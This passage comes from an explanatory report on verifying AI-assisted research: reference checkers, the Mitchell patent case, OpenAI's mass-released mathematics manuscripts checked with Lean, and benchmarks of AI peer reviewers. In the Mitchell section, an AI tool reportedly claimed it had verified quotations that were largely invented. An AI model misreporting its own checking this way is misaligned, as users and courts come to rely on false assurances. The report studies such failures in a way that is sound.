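| Four genuine trials and the fabricated one | 1.75 points | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| Four genuine trials only | 0.5 points | −1.5 to 2.5 |

The treatment appears to work when the reviewers include the fabricated trial, but without it they have no clear evidence of any benefit. The fabricated trial carries as much weight as the other four combined because its author claimed to have studied many patients, and inventing more patients takes no extra work. Its result also isn't suspiciously high, since chance could easily explain why it differs from the others.

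Reviewers often repeat the calculation with each study left out in turn. In this example they would see that the result depends on one trial, but an excellent large trial among four small ones would have the same effect. To tell an invented trial from a real one, they would have to ask for the patients' records or look for signs that the trial took place, such as a registration dated before it began. Selective publication, as with the formulaic NHANES papers, can distort an average without fraud.

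### Looking references up automatically

Software can check whether a cited work exists far more cheaply than it can check a finding. It extracts the reference list from a paper, splits each entry into authors, title, year and identifiers, searches several databases and compares the results with the entry. Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's papers with their program, RefChecker, for about $0.04 per paper. NeurIPS 2025 received 21,575 submissions, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Checking them all at that price would cost less than $900.

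The software also raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five programs on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong titles, wrong authors and works they could not find.

| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
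| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Many errors came from misread PDFs or gaps in the databases. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

As with AI detectors, false alarms can far outnumber real cases when fabrication is rare. Suppose a journal checks 1,000 papers with 50 references each, and one reference in 370 is fabricated, or about 135 in total. A program that wrongly flagged half of the genuine references, as RefChecker did in this test, would produce about 25,000 false alarms. At two minutes per flag, an editor would need about 850 hours to check them. If the program wrongly flagged only 1%, the job would take about 21 hours. RefChecker can get closer to that rate by searching the web again for doubtful cases and ignoring minor slips, as Russinovich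 and colleagues did in their audit.

An author whose real reference is flagged as invented can send the editor a link to the paper, and so can answer the charge much more easily than an accusation of having used an LLM. Checking flagged references by hand is also an effective way to sort them. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references were ordinary irregularities or errors in the databases' records. The remaining 30, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, were fabricated. Badalova and Mayr report that the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics checked the final versions of its accepted papers and found that more than 100 cited non-existent works. Peer reviewers had missed these citations when they approved the papers.

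As more authors run these programs before submitting, fabricated references should become rarer. Careless authors may still cite real papers they have not read, and looking up the references will not reveal this.

### In re Mitchell: one AI tool checking another

Some authors ask a second LLM to check the first one's references instead of looking them up. The patent attorney Brian Mitchell did this in 2025 while representing Magpul, a firearm accessories maker, in a lawsuit over ammunition magazines. He had to file a chart showing how Magpul wanted the court to interpret ten terms in its patents, with supporting quotations from the patents and their examination records.

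Mitchell uploaded the documents to an AI tool and asked it for quotations. He told the judge that, at his request, the tool confirmed that the quotations were word for word and double-checked its work. He then gave the results to a different AI tool, which missed the errors and, in his words, "compounded the problem". Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that only two of the chart's 22 citations of the patents' descriptions were real, and that none of its 26 citations of the examination record were.

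The opposing lawyers noticed problems with two of the terms. Mitchell then went through the rest of his chart and sent out a corrected version the next day, according to Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025). He admitted that he had not checked the citations against the documents thoroughly enough and had taken on more work than he could manage alone. Nikolaidis's *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (2026) reports that the USPTO published an order reprimanding him in August 2026.

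When Mitchell asked for confirmation, he got more LLM text, which could be wrong in the same way as the first answer. An ordinary text search would have been a better check, because it shows whether a quotation appears in a document. He already had all the documents, so he could have searched them for the 48 passages in an afternoon. A search would not have shown whether a genuine quotation supported Magpul's interpretation, but it would have found hardly any of his quotations.

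## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and computer-checked proofs

In the Magpul lawsuit, asking a second LLM to check the first one's quotations only produced more unreliable text. Mathematicians have a better checker, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules. Such programs became much more important to mathematicians on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. Much of the text in these manuscripts is correct, but it is hard to establish exactly what it proves and to absorb it.

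### The release of October 6

The manuscripts concern 372 open problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). One of the strongest results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A 199-page manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

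An unreleased model produced the results. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on about 9% of them. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received a single prompt for most of the problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to read each manuscript, which is an invented but modest figure, one expert would take almost 14 years to read them all with no weeks off.

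The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress don't weaken its results on the others. Unreported failures matter a great deal in the formulaic health papers, but a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so its validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 9 the company had revised 14 others to fix proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics, but three days was not enough time to find every error.

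Parts of the release depend on other parts, so one mistake could invalidate three manuscripts. Another manuscript deals with whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, a problem that goes back to David Hilbert. Its proof uses two new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by October 10.

OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One person would have needed 30 years to submit them all to arXiv under its submission cap, which had taken effect five days earlier. A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect the subject from AI called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. 金融界 reports that Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the group's statement. Others objected that the model is closed. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of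 the model's reasoning for only ten results, so mathematicians can learn little about how the model found the other proofs, though they can check them.

### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the language that mathematicians most often use for this. A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

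```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The next two lines state the theorem that if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. The last three lines prove it by taking numbers *r* and *s* with *a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*s*, then giving *r* + *s* as half of *a* + *b*. The command `omega` does the remaining arithmetic.

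Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the whole proof, so neither `omega` nor an LLM that wrote these lines has to be reliable. Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the last three lines and read only the definition and the statement.

The kernel can contain mistakes too. Lean's developer published a post-mortem in August 2026 on a "soundness bug", the kind of error that can let a kernel accept a false proof. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by running the same steps through a second, independently written checker.

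Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. Authors can save some effort by citing results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems in about 2.5 million lines of Lean, which more than 700 people have built since 2017. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers in the same way.

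A journal that required formal proofs would shift much of the work of checking from reviewers to authors, who would have to supply a proof that the kernel accepts. Reviewers would still have to read the statement being proved.

### When the formal theorem is not the one in the paper

About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. But even if Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, works perfectly, it confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. A person still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper.

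If someone changes the 2 in the definition above to a 4, the kernel will still accept the proof. The theorem will still be called `even_add_even`, but it will be about multiples of four. A reader who looked only at the name and the successful check would wrongly think it was about even numbers.

Xena gives an example of a different kind of mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but allows zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. The risk is greater when the formal statement is true but weaker than the one in the paper, because Lean would then accept a proof of it.

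Some of OpenAI's Lean code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. Xena found about 38 such cases among 290 theorems with code. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI published the code, some of it apparently unfinished, without claiming that it covered the papers' main theorems. If the same share, 13%, applies to all the manuscripts with code, the code covers the main theorem in about 39% of the release.

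Comparing a statement with a paper is quick when Mathlib already contains the definitions, because people have reviewed them carefully. It can be very slow when Mathlib lacks them, as these examples from Leech and colleagues and Xena show.

| Theorem | What a person has to read to check the formal statement |
|---|---|
| No zeta zeros with real part above 7/8 | 9 lines, using Mathlib's definition of the zeta function |
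| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only, no proof) | more than 10,000 lines |

The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the second of these, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Xena reports no known careful check of its definitions, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. If Axiom's system had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would exist. This reasoning is sensible for a theorem that claims a complete list, but it does not rule out a definition that makes a theorem easier to prove, like the 4 in the example.

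Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could complete the check only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. A reader should also look for gaps, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add an assumption as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses, so this check takes little time.

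By November 12, five weeks after the release, mathematicians had not done all of these tests for many of OpenAI's papers. Xena had no reason to expect any to fail. The tests simply take an expert's time, as reading references does, though far less than following a 199-page proof.

### Who reads the manuscripts?

Specialists picked results in their own fields and wrote about them online. Nobody appears to have assigned the manuscripts to readers, as a conference would. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, published a digest of some of the results within two days, and someone else reran the check of the zeta proof. When readers choose for themselves, the most important results get read first, but less prominent ones may not get read at all. There seems to be no count of how many of the 722 manuscripts a person has read in full.

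The way the manuscripts are written has slowed readers down. theHigherGeometer quotes a commentator who found most of the papers, perhaps all, hard to read even for experts. One reader used Anthropic's Claude to produce a better version of the manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. The same commentator predicts that people will eventually understand the proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions, but that each step will take time. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases and will fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

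If a theorem has a formal proof, other mathematicians can safely use it before anyone understands the proof, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the paper. The roughly 400 manuscripts without formal proofs are as uncertain as any other unrefereed preprint.

Some enthusiasts want AI to formalise all of mathematics as soon as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof support the aim but warn that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups suggests one way this could happen. It rests on an AI-generated library in which more than 900 files, totalling over 250,000 lines, feed into a single statement. If a definition in such a library were subtly wrong, every later theorem that used it could be formally valid but about the wrong thing.

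### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI released its next major result more cautiously. In late October it announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that the physicists Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954. It now describes some of the forces between particles, but nobody had shown that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Showing this is half of a Millennium Prize problem.

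The company took the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee decided to check the proof before letting others see it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that on November 3 the committee was comparing the Lean definitions and statements with standard physics and mathematics, and with the informal version of the proof. The informal version had 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). Mathematicians pressed for the proof's release. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that on November 9 the committee announced it was posting the proof, although part was still missing.

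In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. The formal theorem initially offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

The mathematics was right, but the first formal description of it was inadequate. Lean's kernel could not have detected this, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. The problem had to be found by people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. Lean still saved them a great deal of work, because they could concentrate on definitions and statements instead of refereeing 1,147 pages line by line. Even so, five senior experts needed about a month to check this one result.

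The committee defends the delay by arguing that readers are better off getting a proof with an account of what it does and does not establish. It compares the wait to the few days that arXiv's moderators take. But while the committee held the proof, nobody else could help check it or build on it, and five people cannot be expert in everything a proof of that length draws on. The committee concluded that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. It will release what it receives without delay until physicists have discussed the matter openly.

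It therefore published all its remaining OpenAI material on November 25, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the committee's task also covers results on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and on the Standard Model of particle physics. Labelling unchecked work is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on readers heeding the label. The bixonimania preprints contained a much plainer warning, and a journal article still cited one of them.

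### Earlier work and its credit

The committee also found that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. The kernel cannot detect this, because a proof can be valid without citing anyone. Reference-checking software doesn't help either, because it checks only the citations a paper contains. Only someone who knows the earlier work is likely to notice the omission.

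Missing credit harms readers as well as the careers of the people left out. Readers who don't know where an idea came from can't learn it from the earlier paper, which may be much easier to follow than a long machine-written proof. Missing credit also makes the AI's contribution look larger than it was, which matters to anyone using these results to judge what AI can do.

The same complaint had come up in August, when Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported on a dispute over an earlier batch of results. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. The mathematician Fournier-Facio argued that because the company now takes part in high-level research, it should have to meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI is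 better able to do so than most authors, because it could have its model search for earlier work before publishing.

Judging how much a result matters also takes people, because mathematicians who agree on every line of a proof can still disagree about whether others should spend a month reading it. The zeta manuscript, for example, stops well short of proving the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros lie on one line. Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result of a kind that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis. Leech and colleagues found little originality in its methods but considered its significance unprecedented.

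### Patents, medicine and experiments

Formal checking is already spreading beyond pure mathematics. Alonso's *Weekly reads* (2026) lists KAPPA, a tool that uses Lean and AI agents to check the proofs in statistics papers. A later list by Alonso includes an article by Richard MacManus that presents formal verification as a way to combat the large volume of low-quality AI text. This could work for claims that follow from definitions by logic alone, such as a claim that software meets its specification. As with a theorem, people would still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want.

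Most medical claims also depend on facts about the world. A formal proof could establish that a statistical method keeps false findings below 5% if certain assumptions hold, but not that they hold for a particular group of patients or that the patients exist. In the earlier example of five depression trials, Lean could confirm that the combined improvement was correctly calculated as 1.75 points, but the conclusion would still be unfounded because one of the trials was fabricated.

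Patent claims look more promising, because lawyers write them precisely and novelty is a fairly logical test. But the claims are in ordinary language, and parties in a lawsuit often disagree about what the words mean, as they did over ten terms in the Magpul case. Someone would have to settle those meanings before a program could compare anything. Obviousness would be harder to reduce to logic, and testing enablement may require a laboratory.

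For experimental papers, the nearest equivalent to a computer-checked proof is to require data and code so that a reviewer can rerun the analysis, as Avasthi proposed for preprints. This also makes authors do more of the work, and would catch a wrong calculation or a figure that doesn't match the data. AI tools that look for errors in ordinary prose could examine more kinds of paper, but their answers are judgements that someone still has to check. Neither approach can confirm that an experiment took place as described. The most direct test is for another laboratory to repeat the experiment, which may cost as much as the original.

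## AI reviewers: tests of whether they catch errors

An AI reviewer is an LLM-based tool that reads a paper and lists its faults. It can examine ordinary papers, including reports of drug trials, whereas a proof checker such as Lean can check only mathematics that someone has translated into its language. When researchers planted errors in papers, the best AI reviewers caught roughly 60% to 80% of the errors, often for less than a dollar a paper. But some of their criticisms are wrong, and different tools tend to miss the same problems.

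### How a review tool works

The simplest method is to give an LLM the paper and ask for a referee report. One pass leaves little room to reason through a long proof, so an obvious improvement is to ask several times and combine the answers. But if each pass lists ten problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, someone has to read about 100 listed problems to find one that matters, as Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*.

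Newer tools divide the work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that AAAI, a large AI conference, used for its 2026 meeting.

1. It converts the PDF to text and keeps both versions.
2. It makes five passes, on the paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. For experiments and correctness, the LLM can run code to test a calculation. For significance, it can search the web for earlier work.
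3. It combines the findings into a draft review.
4. It checks the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, then revises it.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool splits a paper by theme and uses more computing power on the hardest parts. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built Skepthical and tested it in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. This tool also opens the papers an author cites and compares them with what the author wrote about them.

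Reviewing tools usually produce a list of problems, often with a quoted passage for each. Some report everything they find, while others keep only the five or ten problems they rank highest. Good criticisms can get lost when the tool puts together the final review. In a test of AAAI's system, the pass on significance caught 53% of the planted errors of that kind, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

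### Forty-five scientists grade the criticisms

The most careful comparison with human reviewers is Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). It uses 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose peer reviews and original manuscripts are public. Three AI reviewers read each manuscript, along with any supplementary files and code, and each made up to five criticisms. The researchers also split the human reviews into individual criticisms.

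Forty-five scientists from matching fields then spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each one was correct, how significant it was if correct, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Full marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
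| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong about twice as often as the best human, but their correct criticisms mattered more. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant.

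These percentages probably make the AI reviewers look better than they are. Each had to choose its five strongest points, while human reviewers made about nine on average and could include small corrections. GPT-5.2 made about half as many full-mark criticisms as the top-rated humans. The significance scores are also rough, since two scientists scoring the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. Journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the study cannot show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that deserved rejection.

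The scientists were most impressed by the AI reviewers' thoroughness. The AI reviewers checked statistical assumptions and opened the authors' code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long.

### Overlap and shared blind spots

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also paired criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. They counted a pair as matching if the reviewers made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two humans.

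Part of this sevenfold gap arises because AI reviewers make fewer criticisms. Two AI reviewers with about four criticisms each form about 18 pairs, so a match rate of 21.0% means three or four matches, or most of the list. Two humans with about nine each form about 77 pairs, so 3.1% means two or three matches, or about a quarter of the list. As a share of the list, AI reviewers overlap about three times as much as humans do, which is still a lot for models from three different companies.

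Reviewers who catch the same errors also miss the same ones. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of a paper's errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 16% of the errors, but if they always catch the same errors, they will miss 40%.

The study gives some direct evidence that AI reviewers tend to miss the same criticisms. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that human reviewers made. Three AI reviewers together raised 46.3%, but they would have raised about 61% if they had missed things independently. Some criticisms are harder to think of than others, which would lower the total for any three reviewers. Still, an editor who replaced three humans with three AI reviewers would lose more than half of the points the humans made.

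Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is more promising. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. The second and third AI reviewers add less, and agreement among the three can mislead an editor because they may share a mistake. Two human reviewers seldom raise the same objection, so an editor has good reason to take it seriously when they do.

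### One hundred planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in a paper can tell which ones a reviewer misses. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the models, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting information that a careful reader would want. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

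| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | subscription |
| All 11 systems together | 93 | | |

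Refine.ink did well on study design, statistics and internal consistency but poorly on causal claims and incomplete reporting. It also caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did, so a tool with a middling score can still be useful as a second opinion.

All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of pre-registration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader cannot rule out selective reporting of the kind suspected in the formulaic health papers. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been less than 1 in 6,000. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, and the deletions were especially hard to catch, but seven in 100 is strong evidence that the systems share a weakness.

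Other tests give similar totals. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best combination they tried was GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, a tool from a University of Chicago laboratory that keeps a running summary of a paper's definitions and claims. It caught 71.6% of the errors overall. It caught 85% of flaws in experiments but only 47% of small changes to formulas. Six models together caught 83.3% of the errors.

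Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5, which had similar instructions but no tools.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: Skepthical | Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | Machine learning: Skepthical | Machine learning: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported sources | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
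| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| General | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All types | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

The first row matters because merely looking up a reference does not reveal such errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught far more of them than any other tool, and it was the only one required to open the cited papers. An AI agent that was allowed but not required to fetch them never did. In machine learning, opening the papers made little difference, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature in training.

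The choice of model and instructions mattered even more. When asked in one sentence for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. With detailed instructions, Gemini caught 37.3%.

None of these three tests measured how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have caught. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested.

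### Confident wrong criticisms

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and some of the comments that matched no planted error may have described real faults in the original papers. Checking every comment for two minutes would take about 100 minutes per paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers to estimate how often they raised false alarms. Apart from two small models, fewer than 9% of each system's criticisms were clearly false in astrophysics, and most systems stayed below 10% in machine learning. Criticisms of the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems.

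The scientists in the *Nature* study judged 14% to 18% of AI criticisms incorrect or unclear. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 generated the criticism that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper contained an equation for doing so. In another, GPT-5.2 generated the criticism that a particle physics paper lacked the published detail outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The physicist who scored this called it irrelevant, because CERN collaborations normally keep that material internal. An editor from another field could easily have believed either criticism, because both sounded expert.

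A related objection is that LLMs planted many of the errors in these tests, wrote the reviews and then decided whether the reviews had caught the errors. If all these models overlook the same kind of mistake, the test won't reveal it. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and found 33 clearly valid. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the scoring of caught and missed errors for only one paper.

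Human scoring, as in the *Nature* study, avoids this problem but is expensive. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist 87.9% of the time about whether a criticism was correct, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other. But most of the criticisms were correct, so a judge that approved every one would have scored roughly 85%. A better solution is to have the tool run the calculation or open the source, so that a person can check the result without trusting the LLM's opinion.

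### Advice to authors before submission

The evidence best supports giving AI reviews to authors. An author knows the paper, can usually recognise a misreading quickly, and can ignore bad advice without harming anyone else.

Google tested its Paper Assistant Tool on 29 real errors in 26 mathematics and computer-science papers. These errors had already led to corrections or retractions. Jayaram and colleagues report that the tool found 26 of the errors, while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the tool uses, found 16. A person checked the automatic scoring. The researchers did not count false alarms, and the model may have seen some of the published corrections during training.

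Google had already offered the tool, then running on an older model, to authors before the deadlines of two conferences, STOC 2026 (theoretical computer science) and ICML 2026. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, about 4,500 of them for ICML, and took around half an hour per paper.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
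| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| Found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | not given | 31% |

These effects are substantial if the authors' answers are typical. One STOC author said the tool found a fatal bug in an algorithm in time to fix it. But authors responded for fewer than one in five ICML papers, and satisfied authors may have been more willing to reply. About a third of those who replied did not find the feedback mostly factual.

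Jayaram and colleagues report that 90.7% of ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful. But *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, the organisers' account by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives a figure of 73.3%, based on 869 responses.

Neither trial compared the papers with similar ones whose authors had no access to the tool, so nobody knows how much it improved the submissions. Google's researchers also point out that if authors use AI to remove the obvious faults from a weak paper, it could look stronger than it is, and reviewers would have to work harder to find what is wrong with it.

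### Help for human reviewers

AAAI added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each. At the usual six hours per review, one more human review of each paper would have taken about 138,000 hours. The AI reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewers.

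Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one AI or human review. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. Respondents were also more likely to say that AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained technical errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

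The survey probably shows that many people welcomed the AI reviews, but it is weaker evidence that the reviews were better. Responding was voluntary, and authors may resent a human reviewer who gave them a low score. Authors did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted errors. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to an LLM.

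In AAAI's pilot, only 14% of the reviewers and other committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation. About half agreed that it had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Since every paper received an AI review, nobody can compare decisions made with and without one. The pilot supports using an AI review as an extra check, but the reviews did not save reviewers any time, and some complained that they were too long.

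A reviewer who sees the AI's list of errors first may stop looking for others. For its 2027 conference, AAAI will show reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own, which should help keep the human reviews independent.

Another approach is to have AI comment on the reviewer's draft. ICLR tried this in 2025 in a study of more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews, according to Baumann and colleagues. NeurIPS designed a stronger test for 2026. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, with an LLM, or with an LLM and structured guidance, and the area chairs who rate the reviews do not know which group each reviewer was in. No results are known yet.

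Reviewers who consult the same few models may also start to raise the same points. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that an unusually large share of the criticism in reviews by the newest models concerns papers' appendices. After those models were released, the share of criticism about the appendix in human-written ICLR reviews rose sharply, to 27.6%. The timing is consistent with reviewers copying from LLMs, which many at ICLR and ICML did against the rules, but longer appendices could also explain some of the rise.

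### Deciding what people read

The evidence does not support letting AI reviewers decide which papers people see. The most favourable result comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared strong and weak papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Their best system made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, but they had chosen papers from opposite ends of the scale, such as the most cited and the rejected. When they compared award-winning and other highlighted papers with rejected ones, the figure was 66%, with a wide margin of error. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models' training data may also have included signs of which had become famous. On ordinary ICLR submissions, AI scores predicted the conference's decisions less well than human scores did.

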